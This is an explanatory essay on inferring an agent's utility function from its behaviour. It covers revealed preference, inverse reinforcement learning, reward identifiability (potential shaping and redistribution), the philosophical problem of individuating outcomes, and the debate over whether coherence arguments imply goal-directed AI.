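# Inferring an agent's utility function: the class of candidates, identifiability and verification

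## The inference problem and the classes of candidate utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent prefers. Usually one starts from the function and works out what the agent will do. In the inverse problem, an observer watches the agent act and looks for a utility function that would account for its behaviour. Economists pose this problem about shoppers, biologists about animals, engineers about expert pilots and drivers whose skill they want a machine to reproduce, and, more recently, AI researchers about AI systems.

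A utility function is a compact description of a pattern of preferences, so the agent need not store or consult the function's numbers. The function can describe a shopper, a rat or a piece of software, as long as the agent's preferences have that pattern.

Before looking at any behaviour, the observer has to choose a set of candidate utility functions, called the hypothesis class. The class can be unrestricted, containing every function on some domain, or parameterised, containing only the functions that a list of parameters can specify. This choice affects whether behaviour can identify a single utility function, how much behaviour the observer needs, and whether any observation could show that the inferred function is wrong.

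### Shoppers, controllers and reinforcement learning

The oldest systematic version of the problem is revealed preference theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson began in 1938. Its basic inference is that a shopper who buys one basket when another was cheaper reveals a preference for the basket bought (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). Suppose apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, and a shopper spends 5 on one apple and two loaves, though two apples and one loaf would have cost only 4. The next day the prices swap, and the shopper spends 5 on two apples and one loaf, though the first basket would now have cost only 4. No utility function that always rises with more food can account for both choices, because it would have to rank each basket strictly above the other. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite record of purchases contains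 no such cycle, of any length, then some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the whole record.

Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, treats a theory of the consumer as a pair consisting of a space of options and a class of utility functions. The class rationalises the data if some member of it makes every observed purchase the best affordable one. A class can rationalise data that a smaller class cannot. The first day's shopping, taken alone, fits the assumption that more food is better, but not the narrower assumption that utility is u(apples) + u(loaves), with the same increasing u for both goods, since swapping the two quantities would have given the same total utility and left a coin to spend.

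Control engineers separately studied a similar question. In *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*, Kalaba and Bellman (1963) asked which criterion functions lead to a given optimal policy. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) asked for all the performance indices under which a given control law is optimal, and fully analyzed the problem for a class of linear systems with quadratic losses.

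Machine learning researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. Russell (1998) introduced it in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave it its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They intended it for modelling how humans and animals learn, and for building agents that perform well in domains where the reward is hard to write down.

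Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. Its standard setting is a Markov decision process. Take a delivery robot that works in a district with 100 street corners. The process has these parts:

- The states s are the situations the robot can be in; here, the corner where it stands.
- The actions a are what it can do there; here, head in one of four directions.
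- The transition probabilities give the chance of arriving in state s' after taking action a in state s. A robot that heads north usually reaches the next corner, but a blocked pavement may leave it where it was.
- The reward function R gives a number for each step.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its face value.

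A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and so describes the robot's behaviour completely. A history is the whole sequence of states and actions, and its return is the discounted sum

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

An optimal policy has the highest expected return. The return is therefore the utility of the history, and the reward function R specifies that utility step by step. In the basic version of the inverse problem, the observer knows every component of the decision problem except R.

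### What goes into an inference

Every such inference has three inputs: the data, a behavioural model that links utility to action, and the hypothesis class.

The data may be the agent's entire policy or, more realistically, a finite set of trajectories; Ng and Russell gave algorithms for both. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes the usual record as a log of states, actions and next states, with no rewards. Knowing the whole policy is an idealisation, but a useful one, because any ambiguity that remains with the whole policy will also remain with less data of the same kind.

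The behavioural model is the easiest input to overlook. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Under exact maximisation the agent takes only actions with the highest Q, so a single slip is enough to rule out the true reward function. Many methods therefore use a softer rule. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability

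P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a')),

where the sum runs over all available actions a'. The rationality parameter β sets the amount of noise. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows its behaviour approaches exact maximisation. For a single choice between two options whose utilities differ by Δ, the better option gets probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)), which is 73 per cent when βΔ = 1 and 95 per cent when βΔ = 3.

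This formula can be explained in quite different ways. Kang derives it for a single choice in two ways. In one, the agent always takes the best option, but its utilities include random shocks that the observer cannot see. In the other, the agent gets a bonus for randomising. Over a sequence of choices, both derivations replace Q with a variant that takes later noise into account. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats the result as a separate behavioural model. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find a further interpretation in Bayesian versions of the method, which is that the deviations are errors. If the robot takes the slower road one time in four, that frequency is the same whether the robot made mistakes or had reasons that the observer missed.

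Human behaviour does not closely match any of these rules. Misspecification means that the truth lies outside the observer's assumptions, either in the behavioural model or in the class of candidate utility functions.

### The classes, from largest to smallest

The table lists the most common classes and how many free parameters each would need for the robot and its 100 corners.

| Class | What gets a number | Free numbers |
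|---|---|---|
| All functions of histories | each whole sequence of states and actions | about 10²⁶ for ten steps |
| All functions of transitions | each triple (s, a, s') | 40,000 |
| All functions of state-action pairs | each pair (s, a) | 400 |
| All functions of states | each state s | 100 |
| Neural networks | whatever the network takes as input | one per weight |
| Linear functions of known features | each feature | one per feature |
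| A finite list | nothing; the observer picks an entry | none |

Functions of histories include preferences that no step-by-step reward can express. Suppose the best histories are those in which the robot passes the post office exactly once. If the robot is rewarded for arriving there, it is rewarded again on the second visit. One can fix this by including in the state whether the robot has already been there, so the definition of a state is part of the choice of class. These very large classes also contain functions that fit any behaviour, such as the one that gives every history the same number.

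A reward function over transitions and its average over state-action pairs are equivalent only for one particular set of transition probabilities. Suppose a robot taking a shortcut down some wet steps gets a reward of 5 if it makes it across and −20 if it slips. If it slips one time in ten, the average reward is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5, and an observer can assign that value to the state-action pair. In winter the robot slips four times in ten, so the average falls to −5 and the old value is wrong, though the reward for each transition has not changed. Skalse and Abate keep the larger class, functions of transitions, for this reason. Functions of states alone are an even narrower class. They cannot penalize the effort of a steep climb unless the climb is part of the state.

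Neural networks have no fixed place in the order, because the designer sets the size of the class by choosing the architecture. Only a large network can approximate almost any function of its inputs. In one very large example, described by Rawat and Rust, a Google Maps project fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent.

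The linear class is the classic small one. It supposes that

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a),

where the observer knows the features φ and only the weights w are missing. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adopted it for tasks such as driving, where people can list what matters but find it hard to state the exact trade-offs. In one well-known application, which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recount, researchers learned a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and then used the resulting reward function to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. A linear class is only as small as its feature list, though. With one feature per state, equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere, it contains every function of states.

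A finite list suits problems where the candidates are obvious beforehand. If the robot must be heading for one of five addresses, the observer only needs to find which one best explains its turns.

### A robot with four routes

The effect of the class is easiest to see when the robot makes single choices between whole routes. Two features describe each route, speed and safety, and more points are better on both:

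A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), D = (3, 1), E = (1, 3).

The observer sees the robot choose A over B and assumes exact maximisation, leaving ties aside.

With a linear class, the utility of a route is w₁ × speed + w₂ × safety. If the robot chooses A over B, then w₁ > w₂. Route D scores 3w₁ + w₂ and route E scores w₁ + 3w₂, so D's score is higher by 2(w₁ − w₂), which is positive for every pair of weights that fits the observation. The observer can therefore predict D over E, although the robot has never faced that choice. The observer can't predict the robot's choice between A and D. Weights (2, 1) and (−1, −2) both put A above B, but D scores higher than A under the first pair and lower under the second, where both features count against a route.

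If the class contains every utility function over routes, each route's utility can take any value regardless of the others. Seeing the robot choose A over B implies u(A) > u(B) but does not constrain u(D) or u(E). The observer therefore cannot predict whether the robot would choose D or E, even after watching it choose A over B a thousand times.

For a Boltzmann-rational robot, the linear model predicts how often it will make each choice. If the robot takes A over B 75 per cent of the time, then β(w₁ − w₂) = ln 3. The utility gap between D and E is twice as large, so the robot should take D over E 90 per cent of the time.

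All of this assumes that the robot's utility function is linear, and it may not be. Suppose the first point of speed adds 2 to utility and further points add nothing, while each point of safety adds 1. The utilities are then 2 for A, 1 for B, 3 for D and 5 for E. This robot chooses A over B and E over D, so the linear observer's confident prediction is wrong.

### Identification, learning and verification

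It is easy to run together three questions about such an inference, and they can have different answers for the same robot.

A utility function is identifiable if, given the class and the behavioural model, unlimited data of the kind observed would determine it uniquely. Choices among the four routes do not identify the weights. Weights (2, 1) and (3, 1) both rank the routes D, E, A, B, so an exact maximiser would always make the same choices with either pair. If unlimited data would narrow the candidates to a smaller set but not to a single function, the function is partially identifiable.

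Learning concerns what an observer can infer from limited data. Suppose the robot's choices are noisy and it takes A on three of four occasions. A robot with no preference would take A at least three times in four about 31 per cent of the time, so the observer has learned little. If the robot takes A 300 times in 400, there is no serious doubt that it prefers A. How much data the observer needs depends on the noise and on the size of the class. One measure of that size is the VC dimension, the largest number of yes-or-no questions that a class can answer in every possible pattern.

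Verification starts from a stated claim. Suppose the manufacturer claims that the robot weights safety more heavily than speed. If the robot's utility function is linear and the robot maximises it exactly, the single choice of A over B refutes this claim, and the observer doesn't need to find the weights. Choices among the four routes cannot test the claim that speed counts more than twice as much as safety, because weights (3, 1) satisfy it and weights (1.5, 1) do not, yet both rank the routes the same way. A choice between a route scoring (1, 0) and one scoring (0, 2) would test it.

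## Why an unrestricted class explains every behaviour

If the hypothesis class contains every reward function, at least one will fit whatever the agent does. A constant reward always fits, and so does a reward for doing exactly what the agent did. Neither helps the observer work out what the agent wants.

### Constant and action-copying rewards

Suppose the delivery robot gets the same reward c at every step, wherever it goes. Its return is c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ), which is 10 when c = 1 and γ = 0.9. Every policy has this same return, so every policy is optimal, including the one the observer saw.

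Moving the robot to another district would not help. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show why with a test for optimality that goes back to Ng and Russell. Let R list the rewards of the states, let M be the matrix of transition probabilities when the robot follows its policy, and let N be the matrix when it takes some fixed action everywhere. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every such action,

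(M − N)(I − γM)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every component, where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γM)⁻¹R lists the expected return from each state under the policy, so the test compares a first step under the policy with a first step under the other action. If the reward is constant, all the returns in the list are equal, their average is the same after either step, and the difference is zero. This holds for any M and N, so the constant reward survives any number of experiments in any number of environments. Amin and Singh accordingly don't require an algorithm to recognise a constant reward. An agent that has one may do anything, including behave just like an agent with real preferences, so an algorithm that always recognised the first agent would sometimes be wrong about the second.

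The constant reward works only because it makes everything a tie. An observer might therefore insist on a reward function under which the observed policy is the only optimal one. For a deterministic policy π, which always takes the same action in the same state, there is always such a function:

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

A robot that follows π gets a reward of 1 at every step, for a return of 10 at γ = 0.9. If it departs from π only at the first step and then resumes it, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Any other departure also lowers the return, and no step can yield more than 1, so π is uniquely optimal from every state. The same proof holds if π makes the robot drive into the same wall all day.

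The construction needs a small change if runs can end. Suppose π sends the robot from some corner straight to the depot, where the run stops, for a return of 1. If the robot turns the wrong way instead, it might reach a corner from which π takes three steps to the depot, and collect 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 2.44. A reward of 0 for following π and −1 for departing from it removes this incentive to delay, because following π then gives a return of 0 and any departure makes the return negative.

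Policies that mix actions are harder to fit under exact maximisation. If the robot takes the left road at a fork three times in four, both roads must have the highest Q, and then always going left would be just as good. No reward function makes the mixture uniquely optimal. For a Boltzmann-rational robot with a known β, however, a version of the copying reward reproduces any policy that gives every action some probability:

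R(s, a) = (1/β) ln(π(a | s) / m(s)),

where m(s) is the probability of the most frequent action in state s. That action gets 0 and the rest get negative numbers, so the best achievable return from any state is 0, Q(s, a) equals R(s, a), and the Boltzmann formula gives back π. At the fork, with β = 1, left gets 0 and right gets ln(1/3), about −1.10. The constant reward is much less accommodating here, since it predicts that the robot takes each road half the time. An observer who doesn't know β, or doubts that the agent maximises anything, has still more ways to fit the same behaviour.

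Utility functions over whole histories extend the construction to agents with a memory. One such function assigns a history utility 1 if each of its actions is the one the policy would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy yields 1 for certain, even if the streets are unpredictable, and any policy with some chance of departing from it yields less on average. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) starts from just a single record of behaviour and supposes that the agent's utility function ranks that history above every other.

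Such a fit does not help the observer predict what the robot will do at corners where it has not been observed. Suppose the observer has watched the robot at 60 of the 100 corners, with four directions to choose from at each. There are 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, ways to complete the policy at the other 40. Each completed policy has its own copying reward, which only restates that policy as a reward, and all of these rewards fit the record perfectly.

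### The domain matters more than the shape

What the utility function takes as input matters more than how flexible the function is, so a simpler formula would not necessarily solve the problem. In a small example, an agent can start in state s₁ or s₂, and from either one it can go to end state A or B. It goes to A from s₁ and to B from s₂.

Suppose an agent chooses A over B from state s₁, and B over A from state s₂. If its utility function u depends only on the end state, the first choice is strictly best only if u(A) > u(B), and the second only if u(B) > u(A). No function of the end state can satisfy both conditions, not even a neural network with a billion weights. A function of the transition can make both choices strictly best by assigning 1 to "s₁ to A" and "s₂ to B" and 0 to the other two transitions. This function is linear in four features, one for each transition, so it belongs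 to a class usually considered small.

Each additional starting state doubles the number of ways to choose between A and B, so ten starting states give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A function of the transition can make any of them strictly best, while a function of the end state can do so for only two, always A and always B. With more end states, the observer can draw an arrow from each end state the agent chose to each one it could have reached instead. A function of end states can make all the choices strictly best exactly when the arrows form no cycle, because only then can one number the end states so that each chosen state has a higher number than its alternatives. Afriat's theorem provides the same kind of test for shoppers.

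Both classes still contain the constant function, which makes every choice a tie, so restricting the domain rules out behaviour only if the observer also refuses to explain choices as ties. An observer can also get around the restriction to end states by treating "A, reached from s₁" and "A, reached from s₂" as different end states. If a state may include a record of everything that led up to it, any function of histories can be written as a function of states.

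### How finely to describe an outcome

Philosophers call this loophole the problem of individuating outcomes, that is, deciding when two outcomes count as the same. John Broome illustrates it with a man called Maurice, who chooses home over Rome because cities bore him, and Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he chooses mountaineering over home, because staying home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly. No utility function that gives home, Rome and mountaineering one number each fits all three choices.

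The usual remedy for Maurice's circular preferences is to split staying at home into two outcomes. He then ranks staying at home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then staying at home as a coward. This ranking is not circular, and the new description seems fair to Maurice. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) sets out this remedy before arguing against it.

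Unfortunately, the remedy works equally well for people who have no such excuse. Filipović describes an investor, Herb, who cares only about returns but picks Fiat over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen and Volkswagen over Fiat, because of odd feelings about particular pairings. If we split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", and rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom, Herb's preferences become consistent too.

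Three options make three pairs, and there are eight ways to choose one option from each pair. Six of these patterns match a ranking of the three options. The other two are cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, and no ranking fits them. If each option is also labelled with the alternative it was offered against, there are six outcomes, and each appears in only one pair. No two choices can then conflict, so a ranking of the six outcomes fits each of the eight patterns, and the cycles are no longer ruled out. This is the action-copying reward again, with the pair on offer as the state and the option chosen as the action.

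Broome used this in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) to argue against the view, named after David Hume, that no preference is irrational by itself and that rationality only forbids inconsistent combinations. Mamou (2018) reconstructs the argument in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. If people may describe outcomes as finely as they like, any pattern of choices satisfies the consistency axioms. To make the axioms forbid anything, one must either treat two outcomes as the same unless it is rational to prefer one to the other, or let people distinguish them but require indifference when it isn't. Both options require calling some preferences irrational in themselves, which a Humean can't do.

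James Dreier replied in *Rational preference* (1996) that consistency still rules out some preferences if we also consider preferences that nobody could act on. Maurice can never choose between mountaineering and "home when the alternative is Rome", because mountaineering would then be the alternative, but he can imagine the comparison. If his new ranking is genuine, he must prefer staying home in that case, where it isn't cowardly, to mountaineering. If on reflection he doesn't, his preferences are inconsistent.

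Mamou objects with a variant of the case in which Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice. She likes skiing better than staying at home and Rome better than skiing, and she avoids Rome only when she could have stayed at home, because she would then be homesick there. Her choices seem as reasonable as his, but she fails the test that Maurice passes because she doesn't prefer home to the mountains even in imagination. Filipović raises the opposite objection, that Herb could have every imaginary preference the test requires and his preferences would still look as circular as before. Someone who observes only behaviour also can't apply the test without asking the agent, because by definition no choice can reveal these imaginary preferences.

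Mamou has a different answer to Broome, arguing that decision theory assumes a description containing everything the agent cares about. If Maurice cares only about home, Rome and the mountains, he is irrational. If he also cares about cowardice, he is a different agent with a different decision problem. Which description is right is a question for a separate theory of representation. Filipović doubts that this helps much, because Herb does care what Fiat is paired with, and his choices will always count as rational under a description that includes everything he cares about.

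Broome's rule has trouble with intermediate cases. Suppose Maurice avoids staying home only because he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly. To decide whether "home, feeling silly" is a separate outcome, we must first know whether it is rational to care about feeling silly, which is the question at issue. Filipović concludes that we should stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity, the axiom that forbids circular preferences, is required only in some domains.

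The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz tends to prefer the opposite approach. He would keep a rich description of outcomes and the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility, and put the constraints on the utility function. In a model of regret, for example, winning nothing after turning down a sure prize could count as worse than simply winning nothing, with limits on how much worse. Jean Baccelli and Philippe Mongin, who examine redescription in *Can redescriptions of outcomes salvage the axioms of decision theory?* (2021), consider this hopelessly impractical for regret, and Schwarz grants that they may be right. An observer inferring a utility function has the same two options, a narrow domain or a wide one with constraints on the function. Broome's argument applies to both, because the choices fit any description that is fine enough, so the limit has to come from something other than the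 choices.

### Do coherence arguments imply goals?

The same issue set off a long dispute about advanced AI. Coherence arguments start from the money pump. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap to an option it prefers, and after three swaps it has what it started with and three pennies less. A very capable agent would presumably avoid losing money this way, so its preferences should be consistent, and it should act as if it maximised expected utility. Many people also concluded that such an agent would pursue goals in the world, and would be dangerous if those goals were slightly wrong.

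In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued against that further step. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reduces Shah's case to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function does not make an agent goal-directed. The action-copying reward establishes the first premise, and a robot that twitches at random supports the second. A notion of goal broad enough to give the robot the goal of making precisely those twitches would cover every behaviour. Grace (2021) adds that, since not every behaviour is dangerous, a notion of goal-directedness that fits every behaviour cannot be a reason to expect danger.

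Whether a trade is a loss depends on what the agent cares about, so the argument still fails when it appeals to money pumps. In Grace's example, an airline boasts of having money-pumped a passenger who paid to fly out and back. She ended up where she started but doesn't mind, because she wanted the trip. An agent that cares about whole histories might always want the sequence of trades it makes, in which case no sequence can prove it foolish.

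I think the logic here is simply correct, and most of Shah's critics accept it.

Fernandez calls the argument technically sound, and AI Impacts also grants that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness. They disagree about how much that matters. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues for a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, whereas the older argument claimed that coherence implies it. The best case for such a pressure comes from how developers train AI systems. They grade the systems' results on tasks, and a policy that goes round in circles and wastes resources gets poor grades. Utility functions that assign the highest value to a particular sequence of twitches are possible, but this kind of training gives no reason to expect them.

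A defender of Shah can accept all of this and point out that the argument now relies on a premise about training. The consistency axioms don't determine whether an agent cares about results, its own conduct or the route it took, and the conclusion about danger depends on which of these it cares about.

One response is to build the missing premise into the class. John Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) does this by assuming that an agent acts in a world without chance and has values only over the state at some final time. Coherence then constrains the agent's behaviour, as the example with starting states s₁ and s₂ showed. This restriction is hard to justify for agents in general. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* considers several restrictions and rejects each. Requiring a simple utility function would exclude human values, which are complicated.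 Requiring a function of world states would also exclude human values, since people would prevent past suffering if they could. Requiring a function that humans can understand would wrongly exclude an AI that had extrapolated the values of an octopus, since the result could be quite alien to us.

Others question the earlier step, from avoiding losses to maximising expected utility. Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of the theorems usually cited establishes it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences over lotteries (gambles with known probabilities) can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. It doesn't show what happens to an agent that violates one of them. That requires a money-pump argument, which needs substantive assumptions of its own.

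The axiom of completeness illustrates this. It requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Suppose an agent prefers A⁺ to A but has no view on how either compares with B. A trader could offer B for A⁺ and then A for B, and an agent that accepted both trades would end up with something worse than it had. Critics of Thornley regard this as a money pump that settles the matter, but the agent can protect itself by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. Holding B, it will then refuse A if it once had A⁺, and may accept A if it didn't. Its choice depends on how it came to hold B, so no utility function over the goods on offer makes all its choices strictly best, though a utility function over histories easily fits them.

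## What complete knowledge of behaviour leaves undetermined

Suppose an observer knows the delivery robot's whole policy, including the exact probability of each action at each corner, and has the right behavioural model. Many reward functions still fit, and watching the robot longer would not rule any of them out. How much this matters depends on what the observer wants to use the chosen reward function for.

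### A single choice

If an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, two utility functions produce the same preferences over all lotteries exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The zero and the unit of utility are therefore conventions, as they are for temperature. For example, an agent with utilities 0, 6 and 10 for three outcomes is indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability 0.6 and the worst otherwise. If we multiply each utility by 3 and add 7, we get 7, 25 and 37, and the agent is still indifferent at 0.6, because (25 − 7) / (37 − 7) = 0.6.

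Choices can reveal less than this, or slightly more. An exact maximiser that picks one of the three outcomes reveals only which is best. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities equals β times the difference in utility. An observer who knows β can therefore calculate the utility differences of 6 and 4 from the probabilities, leaving only the additive constant undetermined. If the observer doesn't know β, the scale is also undetermined, since doubling the utilities and halving β gives the same probabilities.

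### Counting the unknowns

The three choice probabilities sum to 1, so they supply only two independent numbers for three unknown utilities. The same shortfall occurs in every state of a Markov decision process. With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy supplies |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, or 300 for the robot with 100 corners and four directions.

A reward function over state-action pairs has 400 unknowns, of which 100 remain free. If the reward is defined over transitions instead, 39,700 of its 40,000 unknowns remain free. Rawat and Rust point out that even more is left undetermined if the observer must also infer the discount factor and the agent's beliefs about transitions.

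Skalse and Abate show that two kinds of change to the reward function account for the whole shortfall of 39,700 free parameters. Potential shaping has one free parameter per state, or 100 here. Redistribution over successor states has |S||A|(|S| − 1) free parameters, or 39,600 here. The two kinds of change don't overlap, so their counts add up to the total.

### Potential shaping

To shape a reward function, choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and set

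R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The robot receives γΦ(s') when it arrives in state s' and loses Φ(s'), that state's potential, when it leaves. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced this transformation in 1999 and proved that it preserves optimal policies. A designer can therefore use it to guide a learning agent without changing what the agent should end up doing.

Suppose the robot is at the depot and γ = 0.9. It can drive straight home or stop at the post office, and from the post office it can go home by the main road or through the park. Let the post office have a potential of 100 and every other place a potential of 0.

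| Step | Reward R | Shaped reward R' |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to home | 5 | 5 |
| Depot to post office | 2 | 92 |
| Post office to home, main road | 4 | −96 |
| Post office to home, park | 3 | −97 |

Under R, stopping at the post office and then taking the main road gives a return of 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6. Under R' it gives 92 − 0.9 × 96 = 5.6. Under both, driving straight home gives 5, and the main road beats the park by 1 at the post office. An exact maximiser therefore makes the same choices under either reward function. Under either, a Boltzmann-rational robot with β = 1 stops at the post office 65 per cent of the time and, when it does, takes the main road 73 per cent of the time. Yet anyone who read R' as a list of the robot's likes and dislikes would conclude that it loves post offices and hates going home.

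The trick works because the credit for arriving in a state, once discounted, cancels the charge for leaving it. Over a whole history, only the charge for the starting state survives:

G' = G − Φ(s₀).

Shaping subtracts the same amount from the return of every history that begins in the same state, so it is the step-by-step version of adding a constant to a utility function. Skalse and Abate also prove the converse, that if a change in the reward function shifts the returns of all histories from a given start state by the same constant, it is potential shaping. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping. At γ = 0.9, adding 1 to each reward is the same as giving every state a potential of −10.

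Shaping can also turn the true reward function into the action-copying one. Let each state's potential be V(s), the best expected return the robot can get from there, which is 5.6 at the depot and 4 at the post office. The shaped rewards are then −0.6 for driving straight home, 0 for going to the post office, 0 for the main road and −1 for the park. The best action in each state gets 0, and every other action gets minus the return the robot gives up by taking it. For a Boltzmann-rational robot, this is exactly the copying reward, so watching the robot in this environment, for however long, cannot distinguish the true reward function from one that only encodes the policy.

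### Redistribution over successor states

When an action can lead to several states, behaviour depends only on the average reward over them. Redistribution is any change that keeps this average the same for every state and action:

Σ P(s' | s, a) R'(s, a, s') = Σ P(s' | s, a) R(s, a, s'),

where P(s' | s, a) is the transition probability and the sums run over s'.

On the wet steps, rewards of 5 for making it across and −20 for slipping averaged 2.5 when the robot slipped one time in ten. A robot that gets 0 for making it across and 25 for slipping also averages 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 25 = 2.5. All its Q values are therefore the same, and so is its policy, even though the first robot is penalised for slipping and the second is rewarded on the steps only when it slips.

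Most of the freedom in redistribution concerns rewards the robot can never collect. If heading north from a corner can lead to only two places, the rewards for the other 98 conceivable destinations can take any value. For each state-action pair, that leaves one free number, which raises the reward for one possible destination while lowering the reward for the other.

### What each kind of policy reveals

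For a Boltzmann-rational agent with known β, Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions give the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution or a combination of the two. One can see why by trying to work backwards from the policy:

1. The log ratios of the action probabilities give the differences between Q values in each state. Setting the best action to 0 gives the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).
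2. The policy contains no information about V(s), so the observer can choose any number for each state.
3. The average reward for each state-action pair then has to be A(s, a) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s' | s, a)V(s').
4. Any rewards for individual transitions will do, as long as they have these averages.

The only free choices are potential shaping in step 2 and redistribution in step 4. The same theorem holds for the maximum-causal-entropy policy, the variant with a bonus for randomising. Its Q values differ, but shaping shifts them in the same way.

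Skalse and Abate also show that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. An observer who knows the noisy robot's policy can therefore work out how the robot's reward function ranks every policy in that environment, including ones the robot would almost never follow.

An exact maximiser gives away much less. Even if the observer knows every optimal action in every state, a reward function R' fits whenever some function ψ of states satisfies

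Σ P(s' | s, a)[R'(s, a, s') + γψ(s')] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly for the optimal actions. Here ψ plays the part of V and can be any function at all. The important difference is the inequality. For a noisy agent, the probability of an inferior action shows how much worse it is, whereas an exact maximiser shows only that it is worse.

For instance, at the post office the robot would take the main road whether the park route from there was worth 3, 3.9 or −1,000. If it is worth 3, stopping at the post office and then going home through the park gives a return of 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7, which is less than the 5 for driving straight home. If it is worth 3.9, the return is 5.51, which is more. The two values therefore give the same optimal policy but rank these two inferior plans differently.

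Skalse and Abate prove that every environment, unless it has only one state and two actions, has pairs of reward functions that share the same optimal actions but rank policies differently. Occasionally the optimal actions determine the whole ranking. For example, if every action is optimal in every state, all policies must be equally good. But if the robot always breaks ties the same way and the observer sees only the action it takes, even the set of optimal policies is uncertain, because an action the robot never takes may be just as good as the one it takes.

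### Moving to a new environment

This ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who wants a second robot to do well in the same streets with the same discount factor. Training it on any of the remaining reward functions gives the same optimal policies as the true one, provided the observer knew all the optimal actions or the noisy policy.

People usually infer a reward function, instead of copying the policy, so that they can use it somewhere else. To measure what can go wrong, Skalse and Abate define a distance between reward functions for a given environment. They remove the effects of shaping and redistribution, scale what is left to length 1, and take half the straight-line distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and a distance of 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on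 the most an agent can lose by optimising one reward function when the other is the true one.

If the transition probabilities change for even one state-action pair, the distance between reward functions that were indistinguishable in the old environment reaches its maximum of 1 in the new one. This holds for every policy the observer might have seen, under all three behavioural models, however small the change. Changing the discount factor has the same effect, as long as the robot's actions affect where it goes.

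A small change in the environment can do a lot of damage because the free changes to the reward function can be as large as we like. The robot slips on the wet steps 10 times in 100, so adding 1,000 to the reward for slipping and subtracting 111 from the reward for getting across barely moves the average from 2.5 (subtracting exactly 1,000/9 keeps it there). If the robot now slips 11 times in 100, the added amounts no longer cancel, and they raise the average by about 11, which makes the steps look much better. With the signs reversed, they lower it by about 11 and make the steps look much worse.

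Skalse and Abate describe two reward functions that produce the same behaviour on a slippery grid but opposite behaviour if the grid stops being slippery. On the slippery grid, an agent heading right moves straight right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability 1/3, and it slips in the same way in the other directions. The first function gives 1 for any rightward move, diagonal or straight, and −1 for any leftward move. The second gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Heading right has an expected reward of 1 under both functions, since (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1 under the second. Heading left has an expected reward of −1 under both, and heading up or down has 0. If the grid stops being slippery, only the straight moves remain, so the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going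 left.

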